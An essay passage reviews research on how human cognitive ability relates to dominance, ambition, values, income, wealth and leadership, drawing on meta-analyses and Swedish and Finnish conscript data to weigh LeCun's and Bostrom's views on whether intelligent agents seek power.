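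The correlations in the collection are not corrected for range restriction, which weakens a correlation when the people studied differ little on one of the two quantities. Students supply 30% of the correlations, and job applicants, employees and soldiers supply almost another quarter. Such groups often vary less in ability than the whole population. If their spread of ability were 80% of the population's, a true correlation of .14 would look like .11.

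### Dominance, ambition and cunning

*Intelligence-Personality Relations* (Stanek and Ones, 2023) reports the results for general mental ability, its term for general cognitive ability. The table below lists the traits closest to a wish for power, with a few others for comparison. The trait descriptions are based on *Personality Construct Definitions* (Stanek and Ones, 2023).

| Trait | What high scorers are like | Raw *r* | Corrected *r* | 80% range (corrected) | People |
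|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Forceful and self-assured; prefer to lead | .09 | .11 | .06 to .16 | 418,630 |
| Ambition | Take the initiative, enjoy competition, try to outdo others | .05 | .06 | -.16 to .29 | 46,473 |
| Assertiveness | Persuade others and get them to act | -.02 | -.03 | -.18 to .12 | 2,061 |
| Narcissism | Self-admiring, entitled, exploitative | .03 | .03 | -.05 to .12 | 8,609 |
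| Machiavellianism | Cynical about right and wrong; deceive for gain | .01 | .01 | -.08 to .10 | 3,247 |
| Modesty | Humble; defer to others to keep the peace | -.10 | -.13 | -.22 to -.03 | 18,561 |
| Managerial potential | Lead fairly and stay calm | .22 | .27 | .11 to .43 | 7,831 |
| Achievement via independence | Driven to achieve when free to work in their own way | .30 | .37 | .12 to .61 | 14,096 |
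| Interest in ideas | Explore many areas of knowledge | .31 | .40 | .20 to .60 | 27,990 |

The figure for dominance combines 159 samples. At *r* = .11, the expected dominance of someone with an IQ of 130 is .11 × 2 = 0.22 standard deviations above average, or about the 59th percentile if dominance follows a bell curve. Roughly 41% of people with an IQ of 130 would be less dominant than the average person. About 14% would be in the most dominant tenth of the population, compared with 10% if dominance were unrelated to IQ.

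Strictly speaking, LeCun is wrong, because the sample is far too large for chance to explain the correlation. But ability accounts for only about 1% of the variation in dominance between people. Stanek and Ones call a correlation of .10 small but "potentially more ultimately consequential". The effects of being slightly more willing to take the lead could add up over a career with thousands of meetings.

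Project Talent, a survey of American high-school students that began in 1960, supplies about 354,500 of the 418,630 people behind this figure, or 85%. A quirk in its questionnaire could therefore distort the whole average. In *Intelligence-Personality Relations Excluding Project Talent*, Stanek and Ones (2023) repeat the analysis with the remaining 158 samples and 64,083 people. The correlation falls only from .09 to .08, or from .11 to .10 when corrected, but the 80% range widens a lot, to between -.03 and .24. In some groups, or on some questionnaires, more intelligent people are probably no more dominant than others, while elsewhere the link may be twice as strong as the average.

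The Project Talent data also make it less likely that range restriction is hiding a strong link. The sample was representative, and the two averages imply a raw correlation of about .09 in that sample alone.

Other results depend on Project Talent much more. Compassion correlates with ability at .21 when the Project Talent data are included, which would offer some hope that intelligent people's concern for others keeps their ambitions in check. The correlation drops to -.01 when those data are excluded, though only 3,021 people remain.

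Confidence may explain part of the small link with dominance. Someone who speaks up in meetings because she usually knows the answer may seem dominant but have no particular interest in power. Stanek and Ones include self-assurance in their description of dominant people, and self-esteem has a corrected correlation of .25 with ability. If self-esteem and dominance correlated at .4 and ability had no other connection with dominance, ability and dominance would correlate at .25 × .4 = .10, nearly the whole link. Without Project Talent, self-esteem correlates with ability at only .15, and the same calculation gives .06, a little over half of the link.

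LeCun's claim, which was about brilliant problem-solvers, fits the results of abstract reasoning tests even better. Fluid ability, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems without relying on prior knowledge, has a raw correlation of .05 with dominance and -.03 with ambition. On tests of induction, in which people look for the rule behind a pattern, the correlation with dominance is .03 among nearly 600,000 people. Links with acquired knowledge are somewhat stronger. Stanek and Ones report in *Of Anchors & Sails* that dominance has corrected correlations of .11 to .15 with mathematical knowledge and skill. Part of this link may come from schooling, either because forceful pupils get more out of school or because doing well there makes people more willing to lead.

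Narcissism and Machiavellianism, two of the three traits that psychologists call the dark triad, are not associated with general mental ability. People who feel superior and talk down to others score slightly lower on ability tests, with a raw correlation of -.08 in eight samples.

The results for reasoning tests are harder to interpret because they conflict. Machiavellianism has a raw correlation of .10 with inductive reasoning, in four samples with 72,153 people in total. But people who say they avoid manipulating others also do slightly better at inductive reasoning, with a correlation of .06 in 132 samples. If Machiavellianism went with reasoning ability, the second correlation should be negative. Both correlations are so small that differences in questionnaire wording could explain the conflict.

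The near-zero figures for the dark traits could hide a modest link with intelligence, because Stanek and Ones used only self-reports in *Of Anchors & Sails*, leaving out other people's ratings and records of behavior. Skilled manipulators have good reason to lie on a questionnaire, and clever ones may lie better. This is less of a worry for dominance, since many people are happy to describe themselves as leaders.

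Managerial potential is much more strongly linked to ability than dominance is. The corrected correlation is .27, so someone with an IQ of 130 would be expected to score at about the 71st percentile for managerial potential. But these scales are poor evidence of what people want, because test designers usually build them by keeping whichever questions good managers tend to answer differently from other people, whatever the questions are about. A high score suggests that someone would manage well, but it may be weak evidence of whether they would enjoy it. Able people seem to resemble good managers more than people who are eager to be in charge. If employers promote people who would do the job well, that resemblance could help able people get power without making them want it.

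### Independence, ideas and values

Able people differ from others in some of the things they want. In the table, ability correlates most strongly with interest in ideas, which helps explain why LeCun knows so many brilliant people who would rather solve problems than run a department. Achievement via independence comes next, with a corrected correlation of .37, more than three times that for dominance. Able people also score a little higher on wanting to be self-sufficient and free of ties to people or places, with a corrected correlation of .13.

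These traits are closer to personal power, meaning control over one's own life, than to power over other people. More intelligent people are also slightly less modest, and Stanek and Ones define modesty to include accepting an inferior position to keep the peace. But someone can dislike an inferior position without wanting a superior one. A freelance translator who turns down every staff job, for example, may not want to give orders either.

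Stanek and Ones left out measures of what people value in life. *Cognitive Ability and Personal Values* (Anglim and Marty, 2024) partly fills that gap with data from 15,552 Australian adults who took tests of verbal ability and abstract reasoning as part of a job application. The applicants also filled in a questionnaire based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which treats power, meaning status and control, as one of ten basic values.

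Applicants with higher general intelligence put more weight on self-direction (independence and creativity), benevolence (helping others) and universalism (understanding and tolerance), and less on security, tradition and conformity. Anglim and Marty highlight these six values in their summary, but not power. This omission is some evidence against a strong link in either direction, though the correlation may not be zero. In Schwartz's theory, power belongs to a group of values that conflict with benevolence and universalism, so if anything, we should expect more intelligent people to value power slightly less.

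Hedrih (2024) reports that the links between intelligence and values were all weak and came almost entirely from verbal ability (*Intelligent individuals tend to value self-directedness and benevolence, study finds*). Abstract reasoning was related only to security and tradition, which better reasoners valued less. Dominance, too, has less to do with reasoning than with what people have learned.

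Few job applicants will admit that they want control over their colleagues, and many will stress how much they like helping others. This would change the correlations little if everyone exaggerated equally, but applicants with better verbal ability may be quicker to see which answers will please an employer. That would make able people look more benevolent and less interested in power than they are, and it would fit Hedrih's point that the correlations come mainly from verbal ability. An anonymous survey with nothing at stake would be a better test.

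People can also support a hierarchy without wanting to be at the top of it. Stanek and Ones report corrected correlations between ability and two relevant traits. The correlation is .22 for tolerance, which includes freedom from prejudice, and .19 for readiness to question tradition, which contrasts with authoritarianism and dogmatism. The second correlation varies widely, with an 80% range from -.06 to .45. Neither scale directly measures support for one group's rule over another, but both suggest that abler people are, on average, a little less attached to established authority. This counts against the view that intelligence makes people favor domination. It is weaker evidence about personal ambition, because someone can oppose the existing hierarchy and still want to lead a new one.

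### Liking power and finding it useful

A dominance scale mostly measures whether people like to lead, which is close to wanting power as an end. Omohundro, Bostrom and Carlsmith are concerned with power as a means to other goals. A correlation of about .1 between ability and dominance is compatible with both their view and LeCun's, so it gives little reason to prefer either.

A doctor who hates managing people might still apply to run her clinic because the director keeps ordering vaccines too late. She would score low on dominance before and after she took over, so the questionnaire would miss the kind of power-seeking that worries Bostrom.

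A few of the results fit his side of the argument. More intelligent people are more likely to believe that they control what happens to them (corrected correlation .23), and people who believe this have more reason to look for the means to act. More intelligent people are also more industrious, a trait that combines hard work with ambition, confidence and resourcefulness. But that corrected correlation falls from .32 to .13 when Project Talent is excluded, and hard work often has nothing to do with power.

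A direct test would give people a goal and let them pay for control. Groups of strangers would divide a sum between charities, and each member could give up part of their own fee to make the decision alone. In some rounds the others would already agree with that member, so control would be useless. In other rounds they would give the money to a charity that member considers a waste of money. The price of control would also vary. If LeCun is right, intelligence should make no difference to who buys control, whereas if Bostrom is right, more intelligent people should buy it more often when it is cheap and would change the result.

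Able people should also buy control less often when it is useless, because they would see sooner that they were wasting their money. Over all the rounds, they might then buy control no more often than anyone else. A questionnaire about how much people like being in charge in general could miss this difference in when people want control for the same reason.

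## How well cognitive ability predicts income and wealth

Intelligent people might gain more power than others even if they don't want it more. Money is the easiest kind of power to check, because several countries have tested large numbers of teenagers and recorded their later earnings. Those who scored higher earn more on average, but in most estimates ability accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in income. Among people in similar circumstances, ability seems to have little to do with wealth.

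### Ability, parents and schooling

In 2007 the Estonian sociologist Tarmo Strenze pooled 65 samples of people who had taken an intelligence test in their youth and whose careers researchers had followed. He reprinted the analysis in his 2015 dissertation, *Intelligence and socioeconomic success*. He included only studies that measured success at least three years after the test, so that a good career was unlikely to have raised the score. He counted people's own income, excluding their spouses'. He also left out samples whose members differed little in ability, such as college students, the staff of a single firm, and a group of gifted children with IQs above 135.

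Strenze averaged and corrected the correlations much as Stanek and Ones did, but counted any sample of more than 7,000 people as 7,000. He considered the best studies those that tested people before age 19 and recorded their success after age 29. The table gives his corrected correlations.

| Measured in youth | Education | Occupational status | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence (all studies) | .56 | .43 | .20 |
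| Intelligence (best studies) | .56 | .45 | .23 |
| Parents' education, occupation and wealth combined | .55 | .38 | .18 |
| Father's education | .50 | .31 | .17 |
| Father's occupation | .42 | .35 | .19 |
| Parents' income | .39 | .27 | .20 |
| School grades | .53 | .37 | .09 |

Income is the hardest of the three to predict, whatever the predictor. Even education, the best predictor of pay in a separate review that Strenze cites, correlates with it at only .29. The link between ability and income also varies by setting. Strenze estimated that the true correlation lies between .10 and .35 in 95% of settings like those of the best studies.

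The correlation between cognitive ability and income depends heavily on age. It is .01 for people in their early twenties, probably because many of the most able are still studying or have just started work. It rises to .31 in the late thirties and then falls to about .24. A study that records income too early will therefore miss most of the link. Strenze found no clear sign that the correlation strengthened or weakened between 1929 and 2003.

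Parents' social position predicts income almost as well as ability does. Of the twelve samples with data on both, ability was clearly the better predictor in two and parents' position in three, while the rest showed no clear difference. For occupational status, ability was the better predictor in all seven samples that showed a clear difference.

Test scores predict income better than they would if parents' position were the only reason for the link. Some sociologists argue that scores predict success only because having well-off parents raises both. But if parents' position correlated with test scores at .5 and with income at .18, and ability had no effect of its own, test scores would correlate with income at only .5 × .18 = .09. The actual correlation is more than twice that. Strenze concluded that ability and background each have an effect, but warned that his measures of background left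 out things like the neighborhood and parents' divorce.

Comparing siblings accounts for more of these influences at once, since siblings usually share their parents, home and neighborhood. *More than General Intelligence* (Edwards and DeYoung, 2026) compared siblings in two American surveys that followed people who were teenagers or young adults around 1980 and 2000. Even between siblings, scores in youth predicted later education, income and occupation. This makes it hard to attribute the link to having rich parents, though the comparison can't rule out other differences, such as one child being healthier or getting more of the parents' attention.

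Edwards and DeYoung also measured narrower abilities, such as a knack for machines and electronics, after taking out general cognitive ability. Together these had 30–57% of the importance of general ability. Because they are statistically independent of general ability, the correlations don't add up. If the same range applies to income, including the narrower abilities would raise Strenze's correlation of .23 to between .24 and .26. Lang and Kell, in *General Mental Ability and Specific Abilities*, consider the narrower abilities more important, since they don't assume that general ability causes what the tests have in common. They agree that abilities matter for a long time, as scores from school predicted income 51 years later.

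Much of the effect seems to come through schooling. *Occupational Success Across the Lifespan* (2025) follows 4,387 Germans from childhood to about age 40. Childhood intelligence predicted their income and status better than their parents' position did, but education predicted both better still. Among people with the same education, neither childhood intelligence nor family background made much difference. So an able German child seems to gain mainly by getting good qualifications, which German employers rely on heavily. It is hard to tell from such data whether qualifications raise income because of what people learned or because employers use them to sort applicants.

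The German pattern was much the same at the first job, at 30 and at 40. This differs from Strenze's result and from that of *A dynamic analysis of the effects of intelligence and socioeconomic background* (Ganzach, 2011), which found that ability matters more and background less as a career goes on. The disagreement may be partly because the German figures start when people enter the job market, whereas Strenze's youngest group includes anyone aged 20 to 24, even students with part-time jobs.

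### What the correlations mean for two people

A correlation of .23 means that cognitive ability accounts for about 5% of the variation in income. The rest comes from other factors and errors in the data.

Another way to read the same number is to pick two people at random and ask how often the abler one earns more. If ability had no effect, the answer would be 50%. If ability and the logarithm of income both follow bell curves, which is roughly true, the probability is

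1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π,

with the arcsine in radians. For *r* = .23 the arcsine is about .232. Dividing by π gives .074, so the abler person earns more about 57% of the time. Someone who bet on the abler person in 100 such pairs would win about 57 bets, seven more than by tossing a coin.

Most random pairs are fairly close in ability, so the last column of the table compares people who are 30 IQ points apart. The highest of the three correlations comes from an American survey and appears in a textbook figure, Macmillan's *Smart and rich?*

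| Correlation of ability with income | Share of variation | Abler of two random people earns more | Someone with IQ 130 earns more than someone with IQ 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| .20 (Strenze, all studies) | 4% | 56% | 61% |
| .23 (Strenze, best studies) | 5% | 57% | 63% |
| .30 (American survey) | 9% | 60% | 67% |

Even 30 extra IQ points leave plenty of room for the other advantages that Grace lists, such as money and allies.

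### Earning more and owning no more

For someone who wants power, wealth is often more useful than income. A surgeon who spends everything she earns can't pay for a political campaign or live for a year without a job. In *Do You Have to be Smart to be Rich?*, the economist Zagorsky (2007) looked at both income and wealth, using survey answers that 7,403 Americans gave in 2004, when they were roughly 39 to 47 years old. They had taken the armed forces' aptitude test in 1980. The .30 in the table comes from the same survey.

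Strenze's pooled data already included this survey, so Zagorsky's results are not separate evidence about income. Strenze's correlation for the survey was .24, lower than Zagorsky's, perhaps because he averaged answers from many years, including some when the participants were young.

Each extra IQ point was associated with $202 to $616 more income a year, depending on the calculation, according to Ohio State University's *You Don't Have To Be Smart To Be Rich, Study Finds* (2007). The study's published abstract gives $234 as the lower figure. Multiplying the university's figures by 30 IQ points gives about $6,000 to $18,500, the range Grace quotes.

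But Zagorsky found no strong relationship between IQ and wealth, defined as what people own minus what they owe. People of below-average intelligence were about as wealthy as more intelligent people in similar circumstances. Scientific American's *A Wealth of Smarts Does Not Guarantee Actual Wealth* reports that people with an IQ of about 105 even had a higher average net worth than those at 110, but this comparison means little because a few rich people can greatly shift an average. For example, one person with $3 million adds $10,000 to the mean of a group of 300.

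Zagorsky compared people "in similar circumstances", holding constant such things as race, education and job status, so his comparison leaves out any wealth that ability brings through schooling or a better job. Each extra year of schooling, beyond a certain point, went with more than $2,200 in extra net worth, The Wilson Quarterly (2008) reports. His result shows that a clever teacher is about as wealthy as a less clever teacher with the same degree, but clever people as a whole may well be richer.

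Zagorsky also looked at financial trouble. The share of people who had run a credit card up to its limit was 7.7% among those with an IQ of 75 or less, 12.1% at an IQ of 90 and 5.4% at 115, then rose to 6% above 125. The rate for the lowest-IQ group may be low partly because they had fewer credit cards. Among those above 125, 11% had missed a bill payment. In the whole sample, about 9% had reached a card's limit and 18% had missed a payment. Zagorsky concluded that being very smart doesn't keep people out of financial trouble, though the highest-IQ group had less of it than average.

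Zagorsky suspected that more intelligent people earned more but owned no more because they saved little, though his data couldn't show whether this was the reason. "Even smart people don't save," he told Scientific American. For example, a surveyor who earns $60,000 a year and saves 10% puts away $6,000 a year, as does an engineer who earns $80,000 and saves 7.5%. After 20 years, each has saved $120,000. The engineer has spent more on housing or holidays but has no more wealth. If the surveyor then inherits $150,000, she has more than twice as much as the engineer.

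Investment makes the gap less predictable. Saving $6,000 a year for 20 years produces about $146,000 at a 2% return and about $221,000 at 6%, while someone who puts it all into a friend's restaurant may end up with nothing. According to Scientific American, one of Zagorsky's guesses is that clever people miss payments because of a taste for financial risk. Divorce was also associated with a loss of more than $28,000 in his results, which is more than most people save in a year or two.

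Zagorsky also cited the old, cheap cars in university parking lots as evidence that clever people aren't rich, but they are at least as good evidence that professors spend little on cars. A professor who drives a 15-year-old Honda may have substantial savings.

### The best-paid 1%

The correlation between cognitive ability and income is modest across the whole population, and a Swedish study found that it is weaker still at the top, where most economic power lies. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) matched 59,000 men's scores on the test for compulsory military service with their later wages, averaged over 11 years around the age of 40. Average ability rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year, where it reached one standard deviation above the mean, equivalent to an IQ of 115. Above that it stopped rising, and the top 1% scored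 slightly lower than the men just below them.

Occupational prestige showed a similar but weaker pattern. Differences in prestige between accountants, doctors, lawyers, professors, judges and members of parliament were unrelated to ability, according to Linköping University (2023).

Keuschnigg and colleagues think luck and family connections explain the plateau. A lucky break early in a career leads to further chances, so the gap between lucky and unlucky people grows over the years. A blog post by Oikofuge, *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners*, describes the model behind this idea. Exceptionally able people are rare, so even if each has a much better chance of reaching the top, moderately able people who got lucky can outnumber them there. On a bell curve, there are about 55 people with an IQ of 115 for every one with an IQ of 145. If people with an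 IQ of 145 were 20 times as likely to reach the top 1%, those with 115 would still outnumber them there by nearly three to one.

The plateau could also come from the test, which sorts men into nine grades. The highest grade includes everyone more than 1.75 standard deviations above average, equivalent to an IQ above about 126, so the test can't show whether the best-paid men are far above that level. But this ceiling can't explain why the share of men in the highest grade falls steeply among the top 3% of Swedish earners. If top earners were exceptionally able, more of them should be in that grade.

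A more serious problem is that Keuschnigg and colleagues counted wages but not capital income. A brilliant founder who pays himself €50,000 a year while his shares gain millions would appear among men with ordinary pay, far below a lawyer on a large salary. If abler men were more likely to own businesses, the wage figures would understate the ability of the richest men.

The economist Marko Terviö tried to repeat the Swedish result in a preliminary draft, *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (2023), using the records of several hundred thousand Finnish conscripts. They also took a nine-grade test, and he also averaged their earnings from age 35 to 45. His results are almost the same as the Swedish ones up to the best-paid tenth, but completely different at the top. There, the relation between ability and earnings gets steeper in Finland, and 29% of the top 1% of earners are in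 the highest test grade. Using finer scores made little difference, which is another reason to doubt that a ceiling in the test caused the Swedish plateau.

Terviö couldn't explain the difference. Finnish owners also turn income into capital gains, and leaving out business income changed his results little. Perhaps Swedish men who later became top earners didn't try hard on the test, which they took before their service began. Until the difference is explained, the plateau shouldn't be generalized beyond this one set of Swedish wages. The University of Amsterdam (2023) also cautions that the Swedish analysis covers only men and only cognitive skills.

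In both countries, the best-paid men are clearly above average in ability, but many men who earn far less are just as able. The top 1% of earners in Sweden have an average IQ of nearly 115, higher than the roughly 109 expected from Strenze's correlation of .23. Averaging pay over 11 years smooths out bad years and sick leave, so single-year surveys may understate how much ability matters over a career.

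### Can't earn more, or don't care to?

A weak link between ability and income could mean that ability isn't much use for getting money, as Grace and Patel would expect. It might also mean that able people could earn a lot more but use their ability to get interesting work, pleasant colleagues and free time instead. For example, a mathematician who turns down a hedge fund to teach number theory lowers the correlation, even though she could have tripled her pay.

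Some of the evidence fits the second reading. Stanek and Ones found that more able people are more interested in ideas and more eager to work in their own way. Lang and Kell point out that people sometimes give up the chance of very high pay for a secure, respected job, such as being a judge. Ability also correlates about twice as strongly with occupational status as with income, as we would expect if able people trade some income for status.

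But parents' position shows a similar drop, which weakens this last point. Its correlation falls from .38 for occupational status to .18 for income, while ability's falls from .45 to .23. The correlation for school grades falls much more steeply. Unless people from well-off families give up pay for status as readily as clever people do, a simpler explanation is that income is hard to predict because it depends on so much else, such as industry, city, working hours and luck.

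If ability does little to help people make money, that is evidence about how much it helps them get power. If able people pass up money they could make, that is evidence about how much they want power, and it suggests that many of them soon reach a point where more money wouldn't help enough with their other goals to be worth the effort.

A first test could use data on hours and hourly pay. If the second reading is right, then among people who work the same hours, ability should predict pay more strongly for those who said in their youth that they wanted to be rich. The Finnish army's records could support a related test. Conscripts took an ability test and answered 218 yes-or-no questions, some of which measured their motivation to lead. Terviö combined this motivation with seven other traits into a single score, which predicted earnings in much the same way as ability did. Analysing motivation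 to lead separately would show whether ability predicts earnings more strongly for men who want to be in charge.

An even better test would be to see what happens when people suddenly need money, for example because their spouse loses a job or their child needs expensive care. If able people had been earning less than they could, they should raise their earnings more than others do, by moving to a better-paid job or taking on extra work. Their pay should rise no more than anyone else's if they were already earning about as much as they could. Researchers would have to compare families with similar savings, since a couple with a year's salary saved can put off taking jobs they don't like.

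## Intelligence in leaders and elected politicians

To gain and keep office, a person has to seek a position, be chosen for it by others, and do the job well enough to stay. Intelligence could matter at any of these steps without mattering at the others. LeCun's remark about political leaders describes only the end result. Researchers can partly separate the steps using Swedish records. Leaders in Sweden are more able than average, especially those in higher posts, but the great majority of very able people never become leaders.

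### Who runs for office

Researchers usually have to guess politicians' ability from their education or earlier pay, and they know even less about people who never ran. For *Who Becomes a Politician?* (2017), Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues instead matched Swedish parties' candidate lists from 1982 to 2010, with more than 200,000 names, to military test results for men born between 1951 and 1980. About 90% of men born in those years took the tests, mostly at 18.

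The written test gave a cognitive score from 1 to 9. Men who scored 5 or more also had an interview with a psychologist, who rated their maturity, energy, initiative and emotional stability. The interview produced a leadership score, also from 1 to 9. The psychologist saw the test result before the interview, so the two scores are not fully independent, though they correlate at only .34.

The table gives the averages for six elections from 1991 to 2010. The percentiles show where each average falls among all men, assuming scores follow a bell curve. The leadership score is compared only with men who had the interview.

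| Men | Cognitive score | Percentile | Leadership score | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole population | 5.1 | 50 | 5.3 | 50 |
| Ran for local council and lost | 5.6 | 60 | 5.6 | 57 |
| Won a council seat | 6.0 | 68 | 5.9 | 64 |
| Mayors | 6.4 | 75 | 6.5 | 76 |
| Members of parliament | 6.7 | 80 | 6.8 | 81 |

Losing candidates also scored above average. Winners and losers together averaged about 5.7, equivalent to an IQ of about 105. If candidates' scores vary as much as everyone else's, a man with an IQ of 130 is nearly twice as likely to run as a man with an IQ of 100. Standard economic models predict the opposite, because able people can earn more elsewhere. Swedish politicians went into politics even though they earned more than average before taking office.

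Not all of this is evidence of a wish for power. Almost all council members keep their ordinary jobs and receive only small payments for the meetings they attend. Dal Bó and colleagues cite research suggesting that people enter Swedish politics mainly because they care about policy or enjoy the company of others who do. Parties also decide whom to put on their lists, so their choices may explain some of the difference.

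The weak correlation between ability and dominance (.11) can't explain much of the gap either. A group of candidates one standard deviation more dominant than average would be only 0.11 standard deviations higher in ability, which is about a third of the actual gap.

If able people seek office as a means to other goals, they should come forward more where office brings real power. The evidence for this is mixed. In parties that always appointed the mayor, the candidate at the top of the list scored 1.9 points above the local average on the cognitive test, compared with 1.4 points in parties that never did. But parties that always appointed the mayor may have had more people to choose from, and top candidates had no larger lead in parties that sometimes appointed the mayor than in those that never did. Among all elected members, the lead was smaller in parties that always appointed the mayor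 (0.9 points) than in those that never did (1.3 points).

### Who gets chosen

Candidates scored about 0.6 points above the average man, and members of parliament scored 1.6 points above him. So more than half of the parliamentarians' lead comes from which candidates reach parliament. Some of it may reflect who tries for higher office, but the parties do much of the choosing. Swedes vote mainly for a party's ranked list, and candidates at the top of the list score higher than those at any other rank. The difference seems to be larger where elections are close, perhaps because a party that might lose can't risk a weak candidate.

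Family background explains less than one might expect. Council members outscored their brothers, and on the cognitive test this gap was 70% as large as their gap with the whole population. Their fathers' incomes were close to typical for their generation. Members of parliament came from somewhat richer homes, with fathers averaging about the 60th percentile of income.

Able people without money may have an unusually good chance of winning office in Sweden. Most candidates there spend less than $600 on their own local campaigns, and the party or outside donors usually cover even that. Where candidates have to raise large sums, wealth and fame could matter more.

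Chief executives are appointed by boards rather than elected, but the pattern is similar. *Are CEOs born leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) used military test results for 1.3 million Swedish men, about 26,000 of whom ran a company between 2004 and 2010. Its measure of non-cognitive ability also comes from the psychologist's interview, but it covers men with low cognitive scores too. The table shows the percentage of men whom the median chief executive outscored. The separate figures for the two middle groups were interpolated from the published score distributions by the method Adams and colleagues used for the other two.

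| Firm's total assets | Chief executives | Cognitive ability | Non-cognitive ability | Both, combined with height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $13 million | 21,937 | 66% | 73% | 77% |
| $13–130 million | 3,266 | 77% | 83% | 88% |
| $130 million–1.3 billion | 672 | 80% | 86% | 91% |
| Over $1.3 billion | 148 | 83% | 92% | 95% |

The typical head of a large firm has the equivalent of an IQ of about 114, but he stands out more for his personality. In the combination of traits that best predicted who would run a company, non-cognitive ability had 58% of the weight, cognitive ability 31% and height 12%. Height mattered less than intelligence for these men, contrary to Patel's suggestion that extreme power may have more to do with height, though ten extra centimeters counted for about as much as nine IQ points.

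The interview measures more than skill, since psychologists gave higher marks to conscripts who were outgoing, persistent and calm, and also to those who showed initiative and were willing to take responsibility. Some high scorers may simply be keener to lead and apply for more promotions. If so, the large weight on this score partly supports LeCun and Pinker's view that power-seeking depends on temperament.

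Family connections can make up for lower scores. Heirs who run their family's firm average 5.7 on the cognitive test, compared with 6.3 for chief executives of firms that no family controls. Family firms tend to be smaller, which explains part of the gap, but heirs still score about a quarter of a standard deviation lower than chief executives of nonfamily firms of the same size.

### Leading well and seeming to

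Intelligence should help leaders do their work, but it may do less to improve what colleagues think of them. *Intelligence and leadership* (Judge, Colbert and Ilies, 2004) pooled earlier studies and concluded that the link between intelligence and leadership was considerably weaker than researchers had thought. A later paper, *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Antonakis, House and Simonton, 2017), reports that the corrected correlation between intelligence test scores and ratings of leadership, such as how effective a leader seems to others, was .17. At that correlation, a manager with an IQ of 130 would be expected to rank at about the 63rd percentile in such ratings.

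Judge and colleagues found support for implicit leadership theory, which holds that people have a mental picture of a leader and rate others by how well they match it. Since that picture usually includes being clever, someone who merely seems clever may be rated as a good leader.

One reason for the low correlation could be that a leader can be too clever for the group. The psychologist Dean Simonton proposed this in 1985. His model works as follows:

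1. A cleverer leader solves problems better, which gives less able people a reason to follow her.
2. They will follow only if they understand her, and the model assumes that they stop understanding when the gap exceeds one standard deviation.
3. People who are abler than the leader can criticize her and offer themselves instead.
4. Her influence is the share of the group who are less able but can still understand her, minus the share who are abler.

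Let *z* be the leader's ability, in standard deviations above the group's average, and let *F*(*z*) be the share of the group below her. Her influence is then

[*F*(*z*) − *F*(*z* − 1)] − [1 − *F*(*z*)].

If ability in the group follows a bell curve, the number of potential followers minus the number of potential critics is highest when the leader is *z* = 1/2 + ln 2, or about 1.2, standard deviations above the group's average, which is 18 IQ points. At that level, 31% of the group are potential followers and 12% are potential critics. An average leader has more critics than followers. For a leader 30 points above the average, only 2% of the group are potential critics, but only 14% can follow her.

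The best IQ for a leader therefore depends on the group. Somebody who baffles a sales team might lead a physics department well. The model also assumes that a clever leader can't put things more simply without seeming condescending. If she can, the penalty disappears and more intelligence always helps, though each extra point helps less.

Antonakis and colleagues tested this on 379 middle managers, mostly from seven multinational companies. The average IQ of their subordinates was probably about 106, so the model predicted a peak at 124. About eight people rated each manager, including subordinates, colleagues and a boss. Ratings rose with the manager's IQ up to about 120 and then fell. Chance could explain the difference between this peak and the predicted one.

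The rise is better supported than the fall. Only 171 of the managers had taken the 12-minute intelligence test. Judging by the average and spread of their scores, fewer than 40 scored above the peak and only about ten had an IQ above 130. The fall appeared only in ratings of good leadership, such as inspiring people and setting strategy. Intelligence had no clear effect on ratings of bad leadership, such as failing to act, although the theory predicted that very clever managers would do worse on these too.

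Antonakis and colleagues stress that their result concerns how managers seem to others, and that a very clever manager could get poor ratings but good results. American presidents may be an example. Historians' ratings of their performance correlate at .55 with estimates of their intelligence, yet the brightest presidents won by the narrowest margins. The psychologist Cecil Gibb joked in 1969 that "the crowd prefers to be ill-governed by people it can understand". That correlation between performance and intelligence may be too high, since a successful president can look cleverer in retrospect. There have also been few presidents, and none took an intelligence test for this research.

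### Psychopathic traits

People sometimes suspect that leaders differ from others more in ruthlessness than in ability. Landay, Harms and Credé (2019) tested this in *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* by pooling 92 studies of leadership and psychopathic tendencies, such as callousness, boldness and a lack of remorse. Credé said that people with these tendencies were "somewhat more likely to become leaders", but that nothing suggested that psychopaths fill every executive suite (Medical Xpress, 2018).

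According to the paper's abstract, reprinted by Medical Brief, the link between psychopathic tendencies and leadership depends on sex. Men with more of these tendencies were slightly more likely to become leaders and slightly more effective in the role, but less likely to lead by inspiring people. Among women, the tendencies had almost no connection with becoming a leader and were associated with being less effective.

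The link between boldness and top jobs could arise because bold men are more likely to apply or because they impress interviewers. In an essay for SPSP, a society of personality and social psychologists, the researchers argue that either way, selection is at least failing to keep such men out. This gives some support to the idea that temperament helps people into power, but the effect is weak, and we can learn little from it about intelligence.

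### Are the smartest people in charge?

LeCun is right that the most intelligent people mostly aren't leaders. Dal Bó and colleagues found that in 2011 Swedish doctors averaged 7.4 on the cognitive test and academic economists 7.0, compared with 6.4 for members of parliament and 6.7 for chief executives with at least 250 employees. The economists did much worse on leadership, averaging 5.9, while members of parliament averaged 6.6 and the chief executives 6.8. Doctors averaged 6.5, nearly level with the politicians, so a lack of leadership qualities can't explain why most doctors aren't in parliament.

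Even so, the highest-scoring men were more likely than others to run a large firm. About 4% of Swedish men get a 9, the top score, on the cognitive test, but 17% of the men who ran large firms did. In Adams and colleagues' data, about 1 in 2,100 men with the top score ran a large firm, compared with about 1 in 9,900 of the rest. Low scores seem to be an obstacle, since only one of the 148 heads of large firms scored below 5.

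American estimates are higher. Adams and colleagues cite a study by Wai, who found that 38.6% of chief executives of Fortune 500 companies had attended a university whose admission scores suggest an IQ in the top 1%. These companies are larger on average than the Swedish ones, which could explain part of the difference. But attending a selective university is weaker evidence of high intelligence than a test score, because money or connections help some students get in.

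About 54,000 Swedish men had a better combination of intelligence, personality and height than the median head of a large firm. Many became engineers, doctors or teachers, but 18,000 of them worked in corporate management, including 3,610 who ran smaller companies. Adams and colleagues doubt that so many managers did not head a large firm just because they didn't want the job. They suggest that luck, connections and the right experience also matter.

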